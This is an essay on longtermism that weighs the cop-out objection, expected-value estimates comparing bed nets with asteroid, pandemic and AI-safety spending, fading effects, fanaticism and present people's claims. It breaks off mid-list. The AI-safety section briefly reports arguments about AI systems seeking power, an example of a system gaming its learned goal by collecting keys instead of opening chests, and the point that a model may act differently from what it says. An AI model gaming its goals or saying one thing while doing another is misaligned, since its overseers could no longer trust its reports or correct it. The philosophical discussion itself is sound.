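# Longtermism and present welfare: the objection that caring for the far future is a cop-out

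## What longtermism says and what the cop-out objection says against it

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks today. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name in 2017, and the view has since become central to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where a given amount of money or effort does the most good. Longtermists usually argue that people who will live thousands of years from now matter as much as people alive today, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that what people do now can predictably affect how those future people's lives go, or whether they exist at all.

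One common response to longtermism is that it is a cop-out. Many people alive today are poor, sick or hungry, and helping them costs money. A person who professes concern for the year 5000 can seem to have found a respectable excuse not to pay. Critics often add that communist governments also told people who were going short that their hardship would lead to a better future.

Longtermism goes beyond ordinary foresight, such as building up a pension fund for 2070. As Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism*, people who call for a long view of climate change or poverty typically have decades in mind, or perhaps a century. Longtermists take seriously the idea that the right choice today may depend on its effects thousands or even millions of years from now.

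### Origins, and the strong version

Derek Parfit did much of the groundwork. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) made population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist, a recognised subject. In 2011, as Singer (2021) recalls in *The hinge of history*, Parfit wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning a dangerous few centuries that humanity has to get through before its descendants can live independently on other planets. Nick Bostrom had already coined the term "existential risk" (2002) and argued that a total utilitarian, someone who ranks outcomes by their total wellbeing, should put reducing such risk ahead of everything else (2003). Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 dissertation, from somewhat broader assumptions, that what matters most is the general path along which our descendants develop over millions,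 billions and trillions of years. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) presented the case to general readers. Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, instead traces longtermism to the transhumanist mailing lists of the 1990s, whose members hoped technology would carry people beyond the human condition.

Strong longtermism is a more demanding thesis, which holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) split it into a claim about which options are best and a claim about what people ought to do. The first claim is that, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in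 the far future than in the near future. The far future here means everything after, say, the next hundred years. If they are right, a government looking for its best policies could start by considering only what happens after that date.

Greaves and MacAskill do not claim that the good people can do in the near future is small, only that they can do many times more in the far future. In *Strong longtermism, irrefutability, and moral progress*, Ben Chugg, a critic writing from within effective altruism, quotes a blunter earlier draft of their paper: when evaluating actions, one can often "simply ignore all the effects" of the first hundred or even thousand years, and treat them as tie-breakers. That line does not appear in the introduction to the 2021 version, but it does more than any other to make the cop-out objection believable.

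The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 people, and another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. The expected values are 10 and 20 lives, so a person who goes by expected value picks the second, knowing that it will almost certainly save nobody. Very large outcomes therefore count for a lot even when they are unlikely. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50% chance of no future people only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects 10 billion people per century for a million years gives 1% credence to a trillion per century for 100 million years, the expected number rises about a hundredfold.

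Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across hits the Earth in the next hundred years at about 1 in 150 million. If such a strike had a 1% chance of killing everyone, as Greaves and MacAskill assume, the extinction risk from this source would be 1 in 15 billion. Longtermists care about even this tiny risk because humanity would not evolve a second time, which makes extinction what Greaves and MacAskill call a persistent state, one the world stays in for an extremely long time once it gets there. Existential risk is a wider term that also covers catastrophes that people survive but that permanently ruin their prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

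### Existence and improvement

"Helping the future" can mean making sure that later generations exist, or making them better off than they would otherwise be. People on both sides of the argument often confuse the two. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, so the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. Extinction cuts the curve off, while making later generations better off raises it.

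Ensuring humanity's survival and improving its future can differ greatly in value. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving future as good as it could be would add 72%, 36 times as much. On these numbers, raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% is worth as much as removing the risk. The inputs are illustrative, and MacAskill concedes that improving the far future is probably harder than preventing a catastrophe.

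The aims can also conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) contains a formula for telling them apart. Let P be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens and K the expected value of the future if none does, with 0 marking the case where someone wastes the resources and 1 the case where someone acts. Then:

gain from acting = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The part before the plus sign is what the action achieves by making a catastrophe less likely, and the rest is what it achieves by changing how good the surviving future is. Suppose terrorists could soon build weapons able to kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently tighten authoritarian control, making the future 5% worse at every later time. If K₀ is 1 and there are no other threats, the government adds 0.01 through survival and loses 0.05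 through quality. Founding it is therefore a mistake, although anyone who looked only at survival would recommend it.

The distinction matters for the cop-out objection because the historical comparison is about improving future lives. Planners told people to go short so that children who would be born anyway could live in a richer country. Someone who pays to prevent extinction is trying to ensure that there are future children at all, and would also die in the catastrophe if alive at the time. But philosophers dispute whether it is good for people to be brought into existence, while hardly anyone doubts that it is good for a child to have enough to eat.

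### The complaint and its three charges

The "cop-out" objection is a colloquial complaint with no canonical text. Its best-known ancestor is a line of the economist John Maynard Keynes. After remarking that in the long run we are all dead, he wrote that economists set themselves "too easy, too useless a task" if all they can promise in a storm is that the sea will be flat later. The critics who come closest to the complaint today tend to make several accusations at once, and these are not all consistent. They accuse longtermists of using the future as an excuse, and so not taking it very seriously, but also of taking it so seriously that they would harm people for its sake.

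**Excuse.** Talk of the future spares the speaker a costly duty now.

1. People with money and power have a duty to help those now alive who are in need, and meeting it is costly.
2. By appealing to future people, some of them avoid that cost while still appearing to be moral.
3. Future people do not in fact have a claim strong enough to cancel the duty.
4. So the appeal to future people is an excuse.

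Crary, Émile Torres and Karpf all press this charge. In the Current Affairs article *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, Torres writes that longtermism leaves rich people "ethically excused" from worrying much about global poverty. Karpf argues in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* that a focus on existential risk "serves as cover" for ignoring other risks.

Premise 2 is a claim about conduct, so it can be true of some longtermists and false of others. Someone who gives away half their income to prevent pandemics has not dodged a cost. They may have picked the wrong cause, but that accusation rests entirely on premise 3. Similarly, the year 5000 could still matter even if a billionaire cares about it purely for convenience. The objection can also be made without accusing longtermists of bad motives. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach, in Carnegie Council's *Long-termism*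 (2022), grant that longtermist philosophers mean well. They worry that investors in a harmful technology, with AI as the main example, fund such philosophers in the hope that the public will think today's harms worth enduring. This version of the objection succeeds only if the funding shifts attention or regulation away from present harms, which someone could check.

**Endless deferral.** The promised benefit keeps receding.

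1. People now alive should give something up because it will do more good for people who come later.
2. When the later people arrive, there will still be a larger future ahead of them.
3. So the same reasoning will tell them to give something up as well, and so on at every date.
4. So the benefit never reaches anyone.

Vaden Masrani presses the cop-out objection most directly, observing that the present moves along with us while the future never arrives. A later essay, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, opens with Karl Popper's older, related protest against sacrificing a generation for an ideal that may never come about.

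If a fund earns 5% a year and its trustees pay out only when waiting another year would not make the payment bigger, they will never pay out. Greaves and MacAskill suggest something similar, a national fund that saves for the far future instead of spending now, but its trustees would pay out whenever an action became available that did enough good for the far future. Whether anyone benefits then depends on whether such an action becomes available.

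The charge succeeds in general only if the reasoning repeats without limit. Premise 2 is plausible, since if humanity has a billion years left, the future will dwarf the present for most of that time. The step from 2 to 3 is weaker, because the longtermist conclusion requires cheap, neglected ways of affecting the future as well as a large future. Greaves and MacAskill make their claim about the world today, and they say they aren't sure it would still hold if 10% of the world's output already went to the best long-term projects. MacAskill accepts that longtermism would stop being true of a society that already cared enough about its descendants. The step to 4 has a gap too. When people prevent extinction, the benefit is not put off indefinitely, because every generation that lives as a result benefits by living. Deferral is a problem mainly for plans to improve the future and for saving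 resources for later.

**Licence.** A large enough future can justify harming the living.

1. The far future could hold so many people that their total welfare outweighs that of everyone now alive.
2. Some act that gravely harms living people would make that future more likely, if only slightly.
3. It is permissible to do whatever has the highest expected value, no matter what it does to the people it harms.
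4. So it is permissible to harm them.

Singer makes this charge, with a comparison to Lenin and Stalin, even though his own arguments about poverty inspired effective altruism. Crary also makes it in an earlier essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Chugg makes it too and compares longtermism with a passage from Mao, but admits that the parallel is weak.

Most longtermists accept premise 1. Premise 2 needs someone to know, with some confidence, that a particular atrocity would help, and it is hard to think of a real case. The charge depends on premise 3, which longtermists need not hold. MacAskill says he does not think people should always maximise the good "no matter what means are involved". The comparison at the centre of Greaves and MacAskill's paper counts only far-future benefits that are available "without net near-future harm". That is a real restriction, but because it only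 rules out net harm, a policy that badly hurt a few living people and helped a larger number would pass.

The arithmetic gives much less protection to a longtermist who does hold premise 3. In the world-government case, it counts against authoritarian rule only because the 5% loss of quality is larger than the gain in survival. If the loss were half a percent, the same arithmetic would favour authoritarian rule, with a gain of 0.01 against a loss of 0.005. The views of the people living under that government would enter the calculation only as part of that half a percent.

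## How a small chance of saving the future is weighed against lives saved today

Strong longtermists have to show that money does more good when spent on the far future than on people alive now. That means comparing a child saved from malaria by a bed net with a very slightly smaller chance of human extinction. Greaves and MacAskill measure both in expected lives saved per $100. To keep the calculation simple, they first assume total utilitarianism and judge actions by expected value, then argue that many other moral views lead to the same conclusion. They can't easily drop the assumption that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it. They concede that the argument fails with even a modest rate of pure time preference, which means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later.

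### The benchmark

Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bed nets to estimate how much good $100 can do in the near future. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, estimated in 2020 that nets save a life for around $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 of a life on average. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that $100 can do in the next hundred years, though they admit that some more speculative project might beat it. They leave out work on the suffering of farm animals and any effects that nets have on the far future.

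The figure has held up fairly well. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), a grant of $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo should avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Each net does more good there because malaria kills an unusually large share of children. GiveWell's rounded average for 2021 was $5,500 a life.

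Good evidence supports these numbers. For GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*, analysts took a national household survey and worked out how long ago each family's province had last held a net campaign. They compared families living near each other on opposite sides of a provincial border, where only one side had recently received nets, and found that campaigns reduced child deaths. The remaining uncertainty is modest, as the middle half of GiveWell's estimates of the grant's cost-effectiveness spans about a factor of four.

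### How many people could come later

To estimate the size of the future, Greaves and MacAskill multiply the number of centuries humanity might last by the number of people in each. If people stay on Earth for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and ten billion live in each century, the total is 10¹⁴ people. If they settle the solar system, the total is 10²⁷, and if they settle the Milky Way, it is 10³⁶. If computers can be conscious, the total could reach 10⁴⁵.

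Unlikely but very large outcomes dominate the expected number of future lives. A 0.01% chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to it. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, which a one-in-a-thousand chance of settling the solar system would supply by itself. Because readers may distrust a conclusion that depends on space travel, they repeat the calculation with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴, which gives no weight to space settlement or digital minds.

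An earlier draft, which Chugg quotes in *Strong longtermism, irrefutability, and moral progress*, used an estimate of 10¹⁵ people. The main estimate therefore grew a billionfold between drafts, although nobody had learned anything about the future that would explain so large a change.

### The benefit ratio

The comparison is meant to establish what Greaves and MacAskill call the benefit ratio. This is the claim that the largest expected benefit people can bring to the far future, without net harm to the near future, is many times greater than the largest expected benefit they can bring to the near future.

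Strong longtermism about which options are best follows if some harmless project can do far more good for the far future than anyone can do for the near future. Suppose the most anyone can do for the near future is worth 1 unit, and such a project is worth 100 units to the far future. Any option within 10% of the best available must then be worth at least 90 units. At most 1 of those can come from the near future, so at least 89 must come from the far future. Anyone who chooses well therefore does almost all of their good there. A similar calculation shows that options close to the best overall are also close to the best for the far future, but only if options that do net harm in the near future are excluded first.

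Greaves and MacAskill call that removal innocuous. But it matters for the charge that longtermism permits harm, because the proof doesn't rule out harmful options. A project that did 10 units of harm now and 1,000 units of good later would be by far the best option in the example.

### Lives gained per $100

Greaves and MacAskill then estimate the cost of three ways to improve the far future. For asteroids, they estimate that $1.2 billion would be enough to find almost all the undiscovered ones more than ten kilometres across. These pose the 1 in 15 billion extinction risk worked out earlier, and they assume that advance warning of a collision would cut that risk by 5%.

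"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses existing estimates of the chance that a pandemic ends humanity in the next hundred years, which range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. It leaves out the method that gives the highest estimate and averages the other two to get 1 in 22,000. It then assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would lower this risk by 1% of its value.

They put the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century at 0.1% or more. They assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

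| $100 spent on | If 10²⁴ future beings | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ | Future beings needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |

The last column is 0.025, the number of lives that $100 spent on nets saves at $4,000 a life, divided by the reduction in risk that $100 buys. With 10²⁴ or 10¹⁸ future beings, nets save fewer expected lives than any other option. With 10¹⁴, nets do about 900 times better than asteroid detection and slightly better than pandemic preparedness, though nets and pandemic preparedness would come out level if nets cost $5,500 a life. Only AI safety still does better than nets, by a factor of 4,000, and it would do better as long as more than 25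 billion people were still to come.

So anyone who doesn't want the argument to depend on space settlement has to rely on the AI estimate, which has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. Their 0.1% figure is a deliberately cautious reading of expert opinion, including a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill cite nothing for their claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes.

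Even for asteroids, which scientists understand much better, the result depends heavily on the inputs. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, also assume 10¹⁴ future people, but they use an older estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would cut the risk from one in a million to one in two million. That saves a life for every $400, or 0.25 lives per $100. Two of the three also wrote the other paper, published the same year, and its figure is about 9,000 times smaller. Asteroid defence is therefore ten times more effective than nets under one set of inputs and far less effective under the other.

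These estimates also apply to the next $100 spent, not to a whole budget. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on its survey of asteroids, and Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $100 of it saved 500 million expected lives in their main case. That is more than a thousand times what further detection would achieve, because the cheap and valuable work came first. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments support from a more expansive kind. Even if a few neglected projects do more good than bed nets today, it doesn't follow that a society should arrange everything around the far future.

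This especially affects the AI estimate. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill could cite only one large foundation that made the issue a main focus, and it spent under $30 million a year. By 2026 government institutes, company teams and many charities were working in the field, so an extra $100 probably does less good now unless the danger has grown too.

### Doubts about the AI estimate

A common reason for expecting a catastrophe from AI is that more power makes almost any goal easier to reach, so advanced systems with all sorts of goals might try to take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that even if power would help a system reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the system will seek power, still less that it will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't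 rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Defenders of the argument reply that developers can't reliably give systems the goals they intend. For example, one system that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks they are far too small to support the conclusion, and notes that many come from very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, since a system may not act the way it says it would.

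Thorstad's criticism weakens the case for a high estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but it is less clear that it lowers the estimate enough. If there are 10¹⁴ future beings, the estimate would have to fall from 0.1% to about one in four million before nets did as well as AI safety. The leading arguments for a danger can be inconclusive even if the danger is greater than that. However, the experts in the surveys may have relied on the same arguments that Thorstad rejects.

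### Effects that fade

Masrani's *against longtermism* quotes an early draft in which Greaves and MacAskill said readers should be inclined to believe strong longtermism "unless and until some objection proves damning". By 2021 they were themselves listing the cost-effectiveness numbers, ignorance of long-run effects, and the reliance on tiny probabilities as the view's weakest points.

A more basic worry is that the effects of people's actions fade over time, so nearly all the good they can expect to do is in the near future. Greaves and MacAskill agree that this is true of many decisions. They reply that extinction is a persistent state, so the effects of preventing it don't fade. Another such state would be rule by a dictator who used superintelligent AI to stay in power and then handed control to a machine with the same goals.

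Longtermists add that critics must do more than show that today's projects are weak, because governments could fund research into better ones or save the money until a good one appears. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to be paid out over 200 years, and by 1990 the gifts had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million respectively. The objection that the effects of our actions fade over time succeeds only if every option is useless and there is hardly any prospect of finding a better one. That is a strong claim, but research is only worth funding if later governments act on it, and saving is only worthwhile if they don't spend the money on something else.

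Thorstad has pressed a more precise version of the worry in earlier work. Preventing extinction this century gives people a long future only if they also survive the centuries after it. Let v be the value of one century and r the chance of extinction in each. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving rises by f × r, so the gain is:

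f × r × v/r = f × v

If the risk of extinction is the same every century, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century of human life, however high the risk is. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future we can expect to save, and the two effects cancel. Longtermists who stress that humanity is in great danger therefore imply that saving it is less valuable, unless they also think the danger will pass.

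If the risk of extinction is a steady 10% per century and ten billion people live in each century, the expected number of future people is about 10¹¹, a thousandth of the restricted estimate. At that size, $100 saves 0.00002 lives in expectation if spent on pandemic preparedness and 0.1 if spent on AI safety. AI safety still saves more lives than bed nets, but only four times as many, so someone who also thought the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.02% would choose bed nets.

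Much depends, then, on whether the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 1% chance that after this century it drops to one in a million per century and stays there. Humanity could then expect to last a million more centuries, and even multiplied by 1%, the expected number of future people is back to about 10¹⁴. It seems hard to be 99% sure that our descendants will never become safe. But it also seems hard to defend any particular probability that they will, and the risk would have to stay that low for an extraordinarily long time. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, is persuaded by the philosopher Richard Chappell's 2023 reply to Thorstad's doubts about the size of the future.

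Thorstad also argues that estimates of the value of removing one danger often ignore the other dangers that would remain, and that they tend to assume the population will be as large as the planet can support. Fertility is now below replacement in many countries, and the population may well shrink. Correcting either problem lowers the estimated value of preventing asteroid strikes and pandemics, which does more good than providing bed nets only if a great many people will live in the future.

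### Other losses that may last

Longtermists usually think extinction is special because humanity would recover from anything less. Parfit thought the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody was greater than the difference between peace and the 99% catastrophe. After the 99% catastrophe, the survivors could rebuild, and billions of years of people could follow. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) accept the ethical argument but question whether humanity would recover.

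They suppose that governments already spend money on preventing disasters in the way that saves the most people now alive. An extra dollar then saves about the same number of present lives whichever disaster it is spent on. Disasters can therefore be compared by dividing the share of all future lives each would destroy by the share of present lives it would destroy. For extinction both shares are 100%, so the ratio is 1. If a plague killed half of all people and the population later recovered completely, the ratio would be close to 0. If the population stayed half as large forever, the ratio would be 1, and preventing the plague would be as good a use of money as preventing extinction.

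Economists have different models of what would happen:

- On Thomas Malthus's model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the numbers recover.
- If social norms decide how many children people have, the survivors have as many as they would have had anyway, and the population stays half as large as it would have been.
- On the model of Robert Barro and Gary Becker, which economists often use for modern fertility, survivors have more wealth to raise children with, but their higher wages also make it costlier to take time off work to do so. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations the population partly recovers from losses below about 13% and shrinks further after larger ones.

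The result is more general for disasters that destroy people and wealth together. If a nuclear war killed half of humanity and destroyed half of its capital, each survivor would have about as many machines and buildings as before, wages would stay the same, and nothing in the economic models would lead people to have more children. Alexandrie adds in the *Summary thread* for *Essays on Longtermism* that all three models rule out recovery only if the disaster also destroys natural resources in the same proportion. Farmland that survived a war could still support a recovery of the kind Malthus described.

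Alexandrie and Eden then apply the idea to saving lives. Suppose a donor spends $5,000 on bed nets, enough to save one person, and also gives that person's community $40,000 of capital, the world average per person. The population rises a little, wealth per head doesn't fall, and under the Barro–Becker model the population stays larger by the same proportion forever. If there will be 10²⁴ future people, $100 spent this way adds 275 billion lives. That is more than a thousand times the figure for pandemic preparedness, but about a quarter of the figure for AI safety, which Alexandrie and Eden leave out of their comparison.

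If the calculation is right, the way to help the far future is to save the lives of poor people and give their communities a lot of money, which would reverse the cop-out objection. But the calculation works only if a model of family decisions fitted to modern economies holds for as long as humanity lasts, and Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to take the number literally. Their chapter in the 2025 book also relies on the 2021 figures for asteroids, pandemics and the size of the future, so the doubts about those figures apply to it too. Greaves and MacAskill would also be wary of the result, because they think it unlikely that the best thing to do for people now is also the best for people millions of years later.

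An Effective Altruism Forum post about the chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, points out that nobody can buy protection only against a plague that kills exactly 35% of people. Spending on vaccines or disease surveillance makes mild, terrible and extinction-level pandemics all less likely. So the choice between preventing extinction and preventing lesser disasters is often less sharp in practice than in theory.

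### Ignorance of long-run effects

Someone could accept that an action's effects last and still doubt that anyone knows whether they will be good or bad. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In its simplest form, it applies to everything people do. Going to the shops today may delay a stranger's journey, change which child that stranger later conceives, and change who is alive in a thousand years. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a shopper has no more reason to expect a good result from this than a bad one, so the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Work on pandemics is different, because the people doing it have some reason to think it will make pandemics less likely.

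Greaves and MacAskill raise a harder case themselves. A longtermist in the Middle Ages would not have thought of the scientific revolution, and might have decided that the best thing for the far future was to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. People today may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that a sensible person can set aside some probability for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and then act on the best estimate available. This defends the rationality of acting on the estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is any good, and it would have defended the medieval longtermist equally well.

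Another complaint is that the probabilities are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill show how a sceptic could get the opposite result. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, far fewer than it would save if spent on bed nets. They think it unreasonable to hold all three beliefs at once, but accept that this is contentious.

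Some philosophers say that when evidence is this thin, a person should have a range of probabilities rather than a precise one. On that view, one option is better than another only if it is better on every probability in the range. If the range includes the sceptic's numbers, AI safety is neither better nor worse than nets. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a reasonable range would include them, but say they are less sure of this than of their answer to people who use precise probabilities. This is one of the paper's more damaging concessions, since the comparison with nets was meant to produce a ranking.

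People also tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones. If a red ball wins a prize, most would rather draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture. That seems to favour bed nets, whose effects researchers have measured. Greaves and MacAskill reply that this attitude is irrational, and that even someone who has it should apply it to how the world goes, not to their own contribution. Suppose you already win $100 if a red ball comes out of the unknown urn. Adding a bet that pays $100 if the same draw is black would guarantee that you win one of the two. Similarly, humanity's survival is already very uncertain, and paying for pandemic preparedness needn't make it more so.

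### Tiny chances of huge payoffs

Many people would be reluctant to give up a certain chance to save lives for a tiny chance of saving far more, even if they knew the exact probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a million trillion). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times more than the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die for nothing. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers such gambles when the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail.

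Longtermists' main reply comes from work by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Most people would choose a 99.9% chance of saving ten thousand lives over saving a thousand for certain. The chance can then be reduced by another 0.1% of itself and the number of lives multiplied by ten, over and over. Each step looks like an improvement, but after about 27,600 steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than saving the thousand for certain. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that at some point a tiny loss of probability outweighs any increase in the number of lives, however large, which is also hard to believe.

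Which of the two is worse is a matter of judgement. Someone might reasonably be more confident that saving the thousand people is permissible than that every step in a sequence of 27,600 is an improvement. Greaves and MacAskill conclude only tentatively that the worry fails, and say that research on alternatives is at an early stage.

They also argue that longtermists don't need to rely on such extreme odds. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is at least ten times the risk of dying on that ride. This argument is stronger for someone who accepts the restricted estimate of the future than for someone who accepts 10²⁴, because the larger number depends on an unlikely future, and that small probability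 must be multiplied by the small probability of preventing the catastrophe.

An individual donor's odds are much worse. If $1 billion buys one chance in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 buys one in ten billion. Fastening a seat belt for a one-mile drive cuts the risk of death by about one in a billion, and Greaves and MacAskill doubt that people do it for that reason. They suggest that someone worried about fanaticism might accept their argument for governments but not for single donors. Yet 100,000 donors giving $10,000 each would supply the $1 billion, and it would be strange if all of them were wrong to give when a government would be right to spend the same money.

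## Whether the living have a stronger claim than people not yet born

A donor could accept all of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates, agree that $4,000 does more good when spent on AI safety than on bed nets, and still ask whether buying the nets is wrong. Giving a kidney to a stranger usually does more good than keeping it, but few people think keeping it is wrong. The estimates support only a claim about which options are best, so strong longtermists need a further argument to show that people ought to choose those options.

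### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Philosophers who think we aren't always required to do the most good usually give two reasons. One is side constraints, which are moral rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would bring about more good. For example, a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five others with the organs. The other is prerogatives, which permit people to give their own lives and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial view, so parents may pay for their child's piano lessons even when the money would do more good elsewhere.

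Greaves and MacAskill think that neither reason helps much when there is enough good at stake:

1. When the stakes are very high, no serious side constraint applies and the prerogatives are comparatively minor, a person ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. In the most important decisions people face today, all three conditions hold.
3. So in those decisions people ought to choose an option close to the best.

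They have already argued that such options are also close to best for the far future. If both arguments work, people ought to choose what is close to best for the far future.

Premise 1 is fairly modest. Someone can accept it and still believe that torture is always wrong, or that parents may always save their own child first. It would also be odd to think that stakes never matter. Kant notoriously held that one shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life, and most people count this against his view. In wartime, people plausibly lose some of their ordinary permission to buy luxuries, live with their families and stay out of danger.

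The premise is also very close to Singer's 1972 principle that we ought to prevent very bad things when we can do so without giving up anything morally significant, which he used to argue that people in rich countries must help the poor. Some critics call longtermism a cop-out because comfortable people owe help to those in need. If that duty arises because the stakes are high and the sacrifice is small, these critics have to explain why the same conditions don't create a duty to people who will live later.

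Premise 2 is most plausible when someone has already decided how much to give and only has to choose where. Either choice costs the donor the same, and neither violates anyone's rights. Wilkinson notes that the duty might cover only charitable donations and other altruistic efforts. The premise is less clearly true of decisions about how much a person or a country should give up in total. The condition about side constraints is meant to rule out atrocities.

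Premise 1, however, mentions only two reasons why what a person ought to do might differ from what is best, which are rules against treating people in certain ways and the person's own projects. If a child who may die of malaria has a stronger claim to help than someone who may live in the year 5000, that claim fits neither category, and the premise leaves it out.

### Whether people must do the most good they can

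Charlotte Unruh is among the philosophers who reject a general duty to do as much good as possible. But in *On our special relationship with future generations*, she argues that present people have special responsibilities to future people because they bring them into existence. She rejects the picture of future people as strangers in a faraway galaxy.

Elsewhere Unruh denies that anyone has a duty to make the future go best. She thinks the duty to help others is limited from the start, whereas a common view is that people must always do more good unless a prerogative excuses them. People have to help often enough, but they can choose whom to help and how, even when a better choice would require little sacrifice. Someone who gives generously to malaria charities would then do nothing wrong by choosing them over future people, however many there might be.

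Richard Chappell, who defends the stakes-sensitivity argument, replies with a story about a drowning stranger. Your finger is on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent not to press it on the grounds that the cause you care about is music. Now suppose a second button would give money to the arts, and you can use only one of the two. Some people may think you can choose the arts. But hardly anybody would think so if the lifeguard button would prevent a genocide instead of one drowning. The freedom to choose one's own causes seems to shrink as the stakes rise.

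Chappell also thinks that philosophers focus too much on duty. A good person deciding where to give asks what is most worth doing, not only what duty requires. So even if Unruh is right about duty, a good person might still choose to give to the far future.

The story is a strong objection to the view that stakes never limit our freedom to choose whom to help. But it doesn't show that the far future should come first. Each victim of the genocide stands to lose as much as the drowning stranger, pressing the button is sure to save them, and almost nobody denies that a thousand strong claims outweigh one. A donor can do far less for any particular future person, and with far less certainty.

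### What $4,000 does for each person

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $4,000 spent on bed nets saves about one life, and that $1 billion spent on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. At that rate, $4,000 spent on AI safety would cut the risk by at least one in 25 billion. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, that would save at least 4,000 lives in expectation.

Individually, though, each of those 10¹⁴ people gains a 1 in 25 billion chance of having a life. If $4,000 of bed nets protects a thousand children, one of whom would otherwise have died, each child gains about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being saved, which is 25 million times as large.

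People alive today would also gain from AI safety, because a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill them. There are about eight billion of them, so cutting the risk by one in 25 billion saves roughly a third of a present life in expectation. On these numbers, a donor who cared only about people now alive would prefer nets, but just by a factor of three.

Whether 4,000 expected lives should outweigh one depends on aggregation, the idea that many people's small benefits can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one person. In *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, Heikkinen (2022) sorts positions on aggregation by what they imply when a rescuer can save either one person from a serious harm or many people from a smaller harm.

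- People who accept full aggregation think that enough small harms always outweigh a large one. They would spend the $4,000 on AI safety.
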